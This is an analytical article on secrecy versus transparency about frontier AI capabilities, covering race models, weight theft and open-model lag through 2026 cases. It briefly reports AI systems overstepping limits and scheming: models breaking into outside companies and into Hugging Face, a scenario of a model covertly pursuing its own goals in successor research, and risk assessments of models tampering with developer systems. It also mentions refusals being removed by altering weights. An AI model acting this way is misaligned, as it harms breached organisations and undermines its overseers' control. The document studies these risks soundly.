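# Secrecy versus transparency about frontier AI capabilities as a safety strategy

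## What can be kept secret, and from whom

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capabilities are at or near the highest of its time. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each is the first to know what its newest model can do. Its staff train the model, test it, use it for their own software and research, and only later, if at all, sell access. In the meantime, the company has to decide what to tell people. Since about 2016, researchers who worry about the dangers of AI have argued over how much companies should disclose. Some think that hiding a model's abilities slows the spread of dangerous ones and somewhat eases competition between developers. Others think that it shuts out people who might catch a mistake, leaves rival companies and governments guessing about each other, and gives a great deal of power to very few people.

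"Secrecy" is a loose word here, because a developer has several different things to hide:

- that a model exists at all
- what it can do (telling outsiders this is capability disclosure, and it need not involve handing over the model or the method behind it)
- how the company uses it internally, for instance to write the code that trains the next model
- how the company built it, including the training data and any algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that get a more capable model out of the same computing power
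- the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever holds them can run it
- the safety evidence, such as test results and records of incidents
- the developer's own goals, plans and governance

A developer can keep information about its frontier AI from rival companies, foreign states, the executive branch of its home government, legislators, independent researchers and the general public. Each kind of information requires a separate choice for each audience. Few of these choices are a plain yes or no, since the developer can disclose only part of the information or disclose it late.

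The choices are separate but not fully independent. Anything the public learns also reaches rivals and foreign governments the same day. One kind of information can also reveal another. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that details about a developer's internal models and computing power could alert competitors to a new training run well before any release.

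### Claude Mythos Preview as an example

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of a model called Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. The company told the public six weeks later, on April 7, in its *System Card* (2026), the technical report that a developer publishes about a model. But the public had already found out by accident. eWeek's *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns* describes leaked documents, first reported by Fortune, that revealed the model while Anthropic was already giving it to early-access customers.

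Anthropic then told the public a great deal about the model's capabilities. The system card is more than 240 pages long and includes the finding that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for that reason, Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Instead, it gave access to some organisations that maintain important software and limited them to cybersecurity work. Such access lets a partner use the model without holding its weights. A rival would learn little from the system card about how the model was made. It describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models.

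Anthropic has publicly summarized its internal use of the model. Charnock and colleagues note that the company said its staff used the model widely during the later stages of its development and reported an average fourfold productivity gain. Such a summary leaves out which parts of the training process the model is involved in and how long it works unsupervised. Charnock and colleagues would reserve those details for trusted third parties.

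Anthropic published an assessment of the risk that the model might tamper with the company's own systems or decisions, with some passages redacted. Its technical employees could read those passages, and it promised to show them to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, had already worked under a similar arrangement for an earlier Anthropic report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, its reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and received responses to more than two dozen questions.

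Access also varies between parts of government. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations. Charnock and colleagues describe earlier work in which both Anthropic and OpenAI let the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, attack non-public versions of the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The British institute got closer to the safeguards than the American public did, although it belongs to a foreign state. Members of Congress have had more trouble getting information. In an August 2026 letter published by the office of US Representative Greg Casar (2026), legislators complained that Anthropic had not released the relevant logs from a separate episode in which its models broke into three outside companies. A follow-up letter from Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic had still not fully answered, including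 what instructions the models had received and what their reasoning looked like.

A developer can also announce a model while keeping it for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed such a model that same August. Staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. On a broader capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead of the company's best earlier model, which thezvi estimates is about a month of progress. The public therefore learned that the model existed and roughly how strong it was, from information about a month out of date, but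 had no access to it. The figures came from Anthropic itself. The company had authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee it, to request external review of such reports, but the Trust had not done so for this one.

A developer can disclose only what it knows. Anthropic admitted it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

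### Bostrom's analysis by type

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was as far as he knew the first academic work to address the question directly. He calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", and he judges its parts by how they affect two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that those empowered by such systems use them for the common good.

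Bostrom is most doubtful about publishing source code and scientific results. Publishing them is good in the short run, because more people can use existing techniques at little cost. Later, though, if every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them reach the front at about the same time. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes another six months. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would be overtaken by any competitor that skips it. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one of them will. The same problem arises with any safety measure that reduces performance. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

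Bostrom weighs this against the hope that openness will stop a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI. He thinks openness probably does make monopoly less likely, but a toy model in his notes complicates this. Suppose each researcher finds any given key idea at a rate $r$ per year and an advanced AI needs $k$ such ideas. A researcher working alone for $y$ years finds any one idea with probability $p = 1 - e^{-ry}$, and all of them with probability $p^k$. For a closed team of $n$ people the probabilities are $q = 1 - e^{-rny}$ and $q^k$, so the team is $(q/p)^k$ times as likely to succeed. With $ry = 0.1$ and ten researchers, the team is a little under 7 times as likely to succeed if one idea is missing and about 13,000 times as likely if five are. When everyone publishes, the winner may only need to add the last idea, and the advantage of size shrinks until it is roughly proportional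 to the number of researchers. Secrecy then favours large companies and national projects, while openness gives a small outfit a real chance of taking the final step by itself. Bostrom says the model is too simple to be realistic, and it also ignores computing power, which small outfits tend to lack.

In a footnote, he treats data as much like science and code, but with added privacy concerns. He sees less at stake with data because many data sets serve one application and have substitutes. This part has probably aged worst, because developers now train general-purpose models on data mixtures they keep secret.

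Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it does not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. He argues that a developer that overrates its model's abilities soon finds out when the model fails at tasks, but one that overrates its model's safety may get no such correction, so outside scrutiny is more valuable for safety. Safety is also a public good, and outsiders have less private incentive to favor work on performance. An unusually conscientious group might lose by letting in less careful people, although Bostrom adds that most groups will regard themselves as unusually conscientious.

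He generally welcomes openness about goals, values and governance. It helps projects whose aims many people share, and a competitor that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat it.

He sees arguments for and against openness about capabilities. If outsiders know what AI can do and what its developers expect next, societies can prepare, people can direct safety money to where it will matter, and a government can see when it would need to step in. But he cites a simple race model in which such knowledge makes the race worse even when it reveals nothing about design. He also raises the option of telling only selected audiences, and the objection that these questions are too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials.

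These verdicts need two qualifications if applied today. First, information that a developer releases long before advanced AI arrives would have spread by then anyway, so Bostrom considers starting open and closing later. But a developer that keeps the right to stop sharing has made no credible promise to share. Second, his worry about a close race depends on giving full weight to future generations. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now has more reason to favor a close race, because it makes a wide distribution of the benefits more likely.

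He was also writing when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu routinely presented their latest work at conferences, and he was asking whether a fairly open field should become more open. The field has since become much more closed about its methods, so his verdicts on capabilities, safety and goals are now the more useful part of the paper. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, had drawn on his analysis to distinguish technical information (papers, data, code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, the make-up of ethics boards). She noted that a developer could publish only part of a program, releasing the code that defines what a system optimises for and withholding the code that does the optimising.

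### Internal deployment

Neither scheme has a separate category for a company's use of its own model, which is now a large part of what outsiders cannot see. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues find this too narrow, because a company can use a model for sensitive internal work while also selling it. Under the strict definition, Mythos Preview would no longer count as internally deployed once the first partner logged in, even though nothing had changed inside Anthropic. It is more useful to define internal deployment as the use of a model inside the company that built it, including for its own AI research, whether or not the company releases it.

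Any model exists inside a company before its release because testing and safeguards take time. Companies may now hold a model back for longer for three reasons. It may be dangerous in the wrong hands, as Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be. It may be an experiment; Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, including Model 2. Or it may be more valuable to the company if kept internal. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company, so a model that can do some of it helps the company build a better model, which does more of it. Selling access early would share that advantage with competitors. Stix and colleagues expected in 2025 that a growing number of the most capable systems would only ever be used inside the company. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI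 employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both held unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold.

Using a model internally also carries its own risks. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview, it held a 24-hour alignment review, its first such review, to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

### The two positions

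An advocate of secrecy can argue that the news that something is possible is itself valuable. When a developer announces that its model can break into every major browser, every competitor, criminal group and intelligence service learns that this is possible and worth paying for. Rivals also learn how far behind they are, when everyone would be better off if they took their time. If rivals can't see its lead, the leading developer can spend six months on safety without frightening them into skipping their own safety work. Even Charnock and colleagues, who want more disclosure, accept that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own automated research. On this view, the developer can still share its safety techniques with everyone and brief a few officials in confidence, without announcing the capability publicly.

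Advocates of transparency reply that hiding a capability leaves the danger in place and keeps people who could object from knowing about it. The people left to judge whether the model is safe have money and reputations at stake, and Bostrom thinks people deceive themselves most easily about safety. Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could end badly. A model that covertly pursues its own goals could work undetected in the research that produces its successors. Or the model could work as intended, and the company could gain so much power so quickly that democratic institutions get no warning. Rivals who are told nothing will still worry, because they have to guess at the company's capabilities, and a prudent government guesses high. Secrecy may also fail if foreign spies obtain information that legislators and independent researchers don't know to ask for.

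Both sides want to avoid much the same disasters, so a good deal of the quarrel turns on matters of fact:

- How much sooner do others acquire a capability once they know that it exists?
- Does a developer that can see its rival's position cut its safety work, or relax?
- How long do technical secrets last, and do competitors and thieves learn them before regulators do?
- How often do outsiders find dangerous flaws that a developer's own staff missed?
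- When states cannot see each other's capabilities, how wrong are their guesses, and what do they do about them?
- Can a developer tell a small audience without the information travelling further, and can that audience check what it hears?

If developers could reliably let officials and outside experts examine a model without competitors learning anything about it, the dispute over secrecy and transparency would be much smaller.

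## Secrecy as a way to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities

How much sooner others acquire a dangerous capability depends on what its developer reveals and who receives the information. A rival company has researchers and data centres and wants to build a comparable model. A criminal group usually has neither and wants to run someone else's model or use a software flaw that such a model has found.

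### What each disclosure is worth

Even revealing only that something can be done can help others do it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, compares this effect to the breaking of the four-minute mile, because once one company succeeds, others realise that they can too and put their effort there. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers, several companies released similar models within months. Epoch guesses that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about a tenth of the computation used to train o1.

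Both examples probably overstate how much rivals gain from the news alone, since some information about AlphaFold 2 was public and OpenAI was letting people use o1. A rival that hears the news no longer has to wonder whether it is spending money on a dead end, but it still has to do the work. Epoch points out that even a company that instantly understood a competitor's methods would need, say, three months for a new training run.

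A benchmark score also shows how large a developer's lead is. This may strongly affect how hard a rival decides to race, but it gives the rival little help in building anything. The score does give imitators a target, which they may reach without acquiring the ability. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the Chinese company Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

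AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, and a competitor that learns which training methods worked can skip many of them. Epoch still doubts that copying makes up for having a tenth of the computing power, partly because large companies copy small ones too. A criminal group without a data centre could not use these methods at all.

When a developer lets customers use a model, a rival can collect the model's answers and train on them, which is loosely called distillation. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that this makes a rival's computing power go several times further. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. So a developer that restricts access to its best model denies rivals one of the cheaper ways to catch up, even if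 everyone knows how good the model is.

Releasing a model's weights is the one disclosure that helps an attacker with no research staff about as much as it helps a competitor, because the weights save the recipient nearly all the work of building the model. Once they are out, the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found few obstacles when it tested recent open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again. A long simulated attack cost them an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, against $85 with the closed comparison models.

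### Aschenbrenner's case for guarding weights and methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for guarding both model weights and algorithmic secrets in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought China would gain little from stealing GPT-4's weights, but he feared it would steal the weights of a model able to do AI research by itself. China could then run many copies of that model, and any American lead would vanish. He wanted the lead mainly to allow time for safety work, and thought that one to two years would leave a reasonable margin while one to two months would leave none.

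He considered methods the more urgent problem, because companies were already inventing the ones that would matter. He estimated that better algorithms were making computing power about three times more effective each year ($10^{0.5} \approx 3.2$). Two years of unpublished progress would therefore be worth as much as a data centre ten times larger, and he thought the total advantage could reach a hundredfold. He thought companies could protect this advantage, because only dozens of people at a company need the details of a given breakthrough, and trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He argued that if security slowed American research by 10%, the country would still have the other 90% of its progress as an advantage, whereas theft would leave it with none.

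In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that without better security, American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. He also expected open models to fall much further behind the frontier unless the secrets leaked. Open models have stayed within months of the frontier. Leaks could explain this, but so could competitors distilling the leading models or working out the methods themselves, in which case tighter security would have delayed them much less than he hoped.

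His argument gives companies one reason to be quiet about what their models can do, though it doesn't require them to hide it. He thought it lucky that the Chinese government did not yet take advanced AI seriously enough to put its full espionage effort into stealing it, and a spectacular announcement might lead the government to take it more seriously.

A 2025 commentary in War on the Rocks warned that the theft of an advanced model could endanger financial markets and critical infrastructure, and named both Russia and China as likely thieves. RAND, a policy research organisation, extended its earlier work on protecting model weights to algorithmic insights, and was less confident that companies can contain the insights. Unlike weights, which can be kept in one secure place, insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

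### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing research helps people who want to misuse a technology more than it helps people who want to prevent misuse. The answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge anyway. Publishing tends to help defenders when a good defence exists and attackers are close to the discovery, but it mostly helps attackers when neither is true. Shevlane and Dafoe criticise AI researchers for borrowing intuitions from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favours defence, without checking that the same holds for AI.

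Suppose a model can find a flaw in a web browser and write a working exploit for it. The browser's maker should hear about the flaw immediately, because the maker can send a fix to most users automatically and because someone else may well find the same flaw soon.

Publicly disclosing a software flaw is riskier than it used to be, because the patch shows where the flaw was and AI models can now use it to build an attack. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examines flaws that have a published patch which some users have not yet installed. Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox patches. From 21 patches to the Windows kernel, where it had no source code to read, it built 8 attacks that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Epoch AI's research page on *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 result in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone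 can download, built attacks from Firefox patches that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, for about $1,000 per attack. These results weaken the old rule that disclosure favours defence, even in software security, where the rule originated.

Suppose a model could coach an amateur through making a dangerous virus. People's immune systems can't be updated remotely like software. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation. Most would-be attackers also lack the knowledge to make such a virus and would not discover it on their own. Publishing the instructions, or the weights of a model that provides them, would therefore help attackers much more than defenders.

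News that the model has this ability, however, could help health officials and companies that sell synthetic DNA tighten their screening. An attacker would also learn which model to look for, but that is of little use if they can't obtain the weights or get past the safeguards. In both cases, the argument for withholding weights and detailed methods is much stronger than the argument for withholding news of the capability, and the difference is greatest in biology.

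### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic followed roughly this division in April 2026, when it publicised what Mythos Preview could do but restricted access to it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company worried less about the model's ability to find flaws than about its ability to turn them into the building blocks of an attack and combine those into a complete attack.

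Anthropic provided the model to defenders through *Project Glasswing*, a programme whose stated purpose was to give them a head start. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In the announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog (2026), Anthropic predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

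Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. The count is Anthropic's own and does not show how many of the flaws the partners had repaired.

CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find and fix 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser, 180 of which Mozilla rated high in severity. Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Not all of the increase is due to Mythos Preview, since the monthly number had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits its engineers' better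 techniques for steering such models and filtering out false alarms.

How long the head start lasted depends on what counts as a comparable model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. OpenAI can't have built it in response, because sixteen days is too short for a training run. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* argues that the two models were less alike than they looked, because many of the tests first used to compare them were too easy to show the difference. On harder tests, Mythos Preview was well ahead at building attacks.

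The same disagreement came up over Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June. SecureWorld's *Alert* described it as roughly level with Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but CAISI, in the US, put its overall cyber ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks.

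GLM-5.3 came closer to matching Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first, an arrangement similar to Glasswing but smaller. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. Anthropic's researchers could also weaken GLM-5.3's refusals by altering the weights, and the model could still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that open weights are dangerous, so independent confirmation would be welcome. If the result holds, then on this one test the restriction on Mythos Preview kept a comparable ability out of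 general circulation for a little under five months after the model was announced, or about six months after Anthropic's own staff got it.

### How many months secrecy buys

A single model is weak evidence, but several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general. Epoch AI measured the lag in May 2026 with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day since January, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. This test is lenient, because the open model only has to score higher in 5% of statistical resamplings. The average lag was four months by this test, and six when Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher.

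AISI's July 2026 comparison covers only cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this network as a model almost seven months older. The network has nobody defending it, and AISI treats this second comparison as the weaker evidence.

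Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured how long a human expert would need to do the hacking tasks that models can do. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, that time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models are about 5.7 months behind closed ones. Open models can therefore do tasks about half as long as closed models can.

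| Measured by | Ability | Period or model | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | general | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | general | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI | cyber | models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | cyber | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | cyber attacks | 2026 | 5.7 months |
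| Epoch AI | cyber | GLM-5.3, 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models may lag further behind closed ones than public benchmarks and release dates suggest. They tend to do worse on private tests, where developers cannot train them on the questions. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so counting from release dates understates the lag.

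These figures show that withholding weights and methods together delays the spread of cyber abilities by about four to seven months in 2026. If a rival needs three months for a training run regardless of what it knows, secrecy about methods can account for at most one to four months of that delay. This estimate is crude and leaves out the cost of the computing power.

The lag does not show how much hiding a capability slows its spread, because it arose even though the closed developers announced these models and sold access to most of them. Secrecy can add at most as much delay as the time the developer stays silent, and it delays only rivals who were not already working in the same direction. It would have added no delay in the case of OpenAI and GPT-5.5.

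It is harder to tell whether secrecy would have slowed Z.ai. Axios reported that the company trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, so Anthropic's announcement may have influenced what Z.ai worked on. But eWeek reported that the company described the cyber skills as emergent, and if they did emerge from general training, they would have appeared without any announcement. GLM-5.2 was already good at finding flaws in June, so it is unlikely that Z.ai only took up the subject in April. A reasonable guess is that complete silence about Mythos Preview would have delayed Z.ai by some weeks at most.

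### Whether defenders can use the time

Critics of secrecy reply that delay helps only if defenders know what is coming. For software this is largely right. People with access to the model found the 10,000 flaws, and nearly all of those flaws would still have been there after five months if Anthropic had kept the model entirely to itself. AISI likewise describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

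Anthropic could instead have briefed its partners in confidence and announced nothing, as an advocate of secrecy might suggest, and this could have worked for a few weeks. But the model's existence had already leaked, and work on this scale is hard to hide. Anyone who follows Firefox would notice a month with 423 security fixes, and the fixes can show an attacker where to look. Mozilla normally keeps detailed reports of flaws private for several months after fixing them, but it made an exception this time because it thought other software makers needed to act urgently.

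A confidential programme also leaves out organisations such as hospitals, which will not get Mythos Preview but can install updates faster if someone explains why they should. AISI says that the jumps in capability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats.

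Knowing about a dangerous capability may not be enough to defend against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, as saying that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. But the same article reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The spread of a capability therefore also helps defenders who were not on any list of partners.

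The reply is weakest where defenders can do little quickly. If a model could help an amateur make a virus, withholding its weights would protect people in the meantime, even if no health official knew about the model. But open models are four to seven months behind the frontier. If the lag is similar in biology, they would gain the same capability before anyone could develop a vaccine, even at the speed of the Covid-19 vaccines in 2020.

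## Whether knowing a rival's capabilities makes a race more dangerous

Withholding weights and methods can keep a capability from criminals and weaker companies for some months, but it does little to stop a rival that is about to develop the capability itself. The argument for secrecy towards that rival is that a company may drop some of its safety work to get in front if it knows it is three weeks behind, but may not if it can't see the gap. Several researchers who have built formal models of such races disagree about whether ignorance helps.

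### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) introduced a model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability $x$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is $x - s$, and the team with the highest performance always wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$ and otherwise works as intended.

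A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. The teams don't mind who wins when $e = 0$, but consider a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster when $e = 1$.

Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. Safety always runs from 0 to 1, so $\mu$ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If $\mu = 1$, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If $\mu = 4$, it gains a quarter of that gap.

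Armstrong and colleagues then ask how safe the winner will be if nobody knows any team's capability, if each team knows only its own, and if all capabilities are public. In each case they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

### A worked example with two teams

If two teams have $e = 1$ and neither knows even its own capability, both choose the same safety level $s$ and each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ more than losing, so it gains $\varepsilon s/\mu$. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it runs an extra risk $\varepsilon$ of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by $\varepsilon/2$. The gain and loss balance at $s = \mu/2$. With $\mu = 1$ the risk of disaster is 50%, and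 with $\mu = 2$ both teams are completely safe.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a strong team expects to win and can take precautions. A weak team can win only if its rival is also weak, so it takes more risk. In equilibrium, a team with capability $x$ chooses safety level $s = x/2$, and the stronger team always wins. If capabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and $\mu$, the stronger of two teams has an average capability of $2\mu/3$, so the winner's average safety is $\mu/3$ as long as $\mu$ is no more than 2.

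When all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the leader's margin $D$. To overtake a leader whose safety is $s$, the second team has to go just below $s - D$, for a payoff of about $s - D$. If it accepts defeat, its payoff is $(1 - e)s$. The two payoffs are equal at $s = D/e$, which is the most safety the leader can choose, up to a cap of 1, without giving the second team a reason to challenge. With $e = 1$, this maximum equals the leader's margin. The average margin between two random teams is $\mu/3$, so when $\mu$ is also 1, average safety is the same as when capabilities are private.

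For $\mu = 2$, the two cases give different results. When capabilities are public, the leader is ahead by more than 1 in a quarter of races, and it can't use the surplus because it is already completely safe. Its average safety across all races is therefore 7/12, compared with 8/12 in the private case.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity $e$ | Importance of capability $\mu$ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
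|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

With private information, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its opponent is weak too. The probability of this falls as $1/\mu^2$ as $\mu$ grows. With public information, the danger arises when two teams know they are close in capability. This can happen however capable they both are, so its probability falls only as $1/\mu$. The model's case against publicity therefore applies mainly to two strong teams that are nearly equal in capability.

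Lower enmity can reverse the result. Halving $e$ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety that a leader with a known margin can maintain, since $s = D/e$. When two teams' capabilities are private, $s = x/(1 + e)$, so the same change raises safety only from $x/2$ to $x/1.5$. According to the paper's abstract, danger increases the more teams know about each other, with no exceptions given. According to the body, public information can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little. The fourth row of the table is such a case.

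Adding more teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With five teams, $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, the risk is 60% when no team knows any team's capability, 67% when each knows only its own, and 67% when all capabilities are public, so what the teams know makes little difference.

The table's safest column is the one where no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, but that isn't a realistic option. Developers know roughly how capable they are, and they can't make a model safe without finding out what it does. Armstrong and colleagues justify including the column by saying that AI researchers know their resources but not how hard the problem is. That is still partly true, because a developer can know its model's test scores precisely and have little idea how far it is from an AI that would end the race. Policy can affect whether information is private or public. In the table, private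 information is safer in three rows, public information is safer in one, and they tie in one.

### When a small lead does not settle the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, object to the assumption that the best performer always wins. Research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind often gets there first. They keep most of the older model but let the chance of winning depend on the size of the lead. A team whose performance is ahead by $d$ wins with probability

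$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-md)}$$

where $m$ is decisiveness, or how surely a small lead in performance leads to victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if $m = 1$, 65% if $m = 6$ and 88% if $m = 20$. As $m$ grows without limit, the leader is certain to win and the results are those of the 2013 model.

If the race is barely decisive ($m$ close to zero), nobody takes risks, because cutting corners barely improves a team's chance of winning. The danger usually rises with $m$, but how sharply it changes depends on whether rivals know each other's capabilities. Suppose two rivals know that they are level. If the race is very decisive, each knows that slightly less safety would almost guarantee victory, so both keep undercutting each other on safety. If it is less decisive, the same cut barely changes the odds, so both quickly become more careful. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's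 capabilities adjusts much more slowly, because it cuts safety out of fear that it is far behind.

In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with $\mu = 1.44$ and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer below about $m = 6$ and private information is safer above it. That threshold is high. The average capability gap in this example is 0.48, and at $m = 5$, where public information is still safer, a side with a lead that size wins 92% of the time if both sides take the same precautions. Secrecy also offers little benefit when the leader is certain to win, because the 2013 formulas then put the risk at about 49% for these values whether capabilities are private or public.

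This is one selected example, and a larger $\mu$ makes secrecy look better in very decisive races, as the third row of the table shows. Still, the example considerably weakens the original warning. Public information is worse when enmity is high and a narrow lead nearly guarantees victory. Unless both conditions hold, the models give no general reason to hide capabilities from a rival.

### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

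So far, AI has not been a decisive race in this sense, because a company that is second this spring can take the lead in the autumn. GPT-5.5 came out sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and open models are only months behind.

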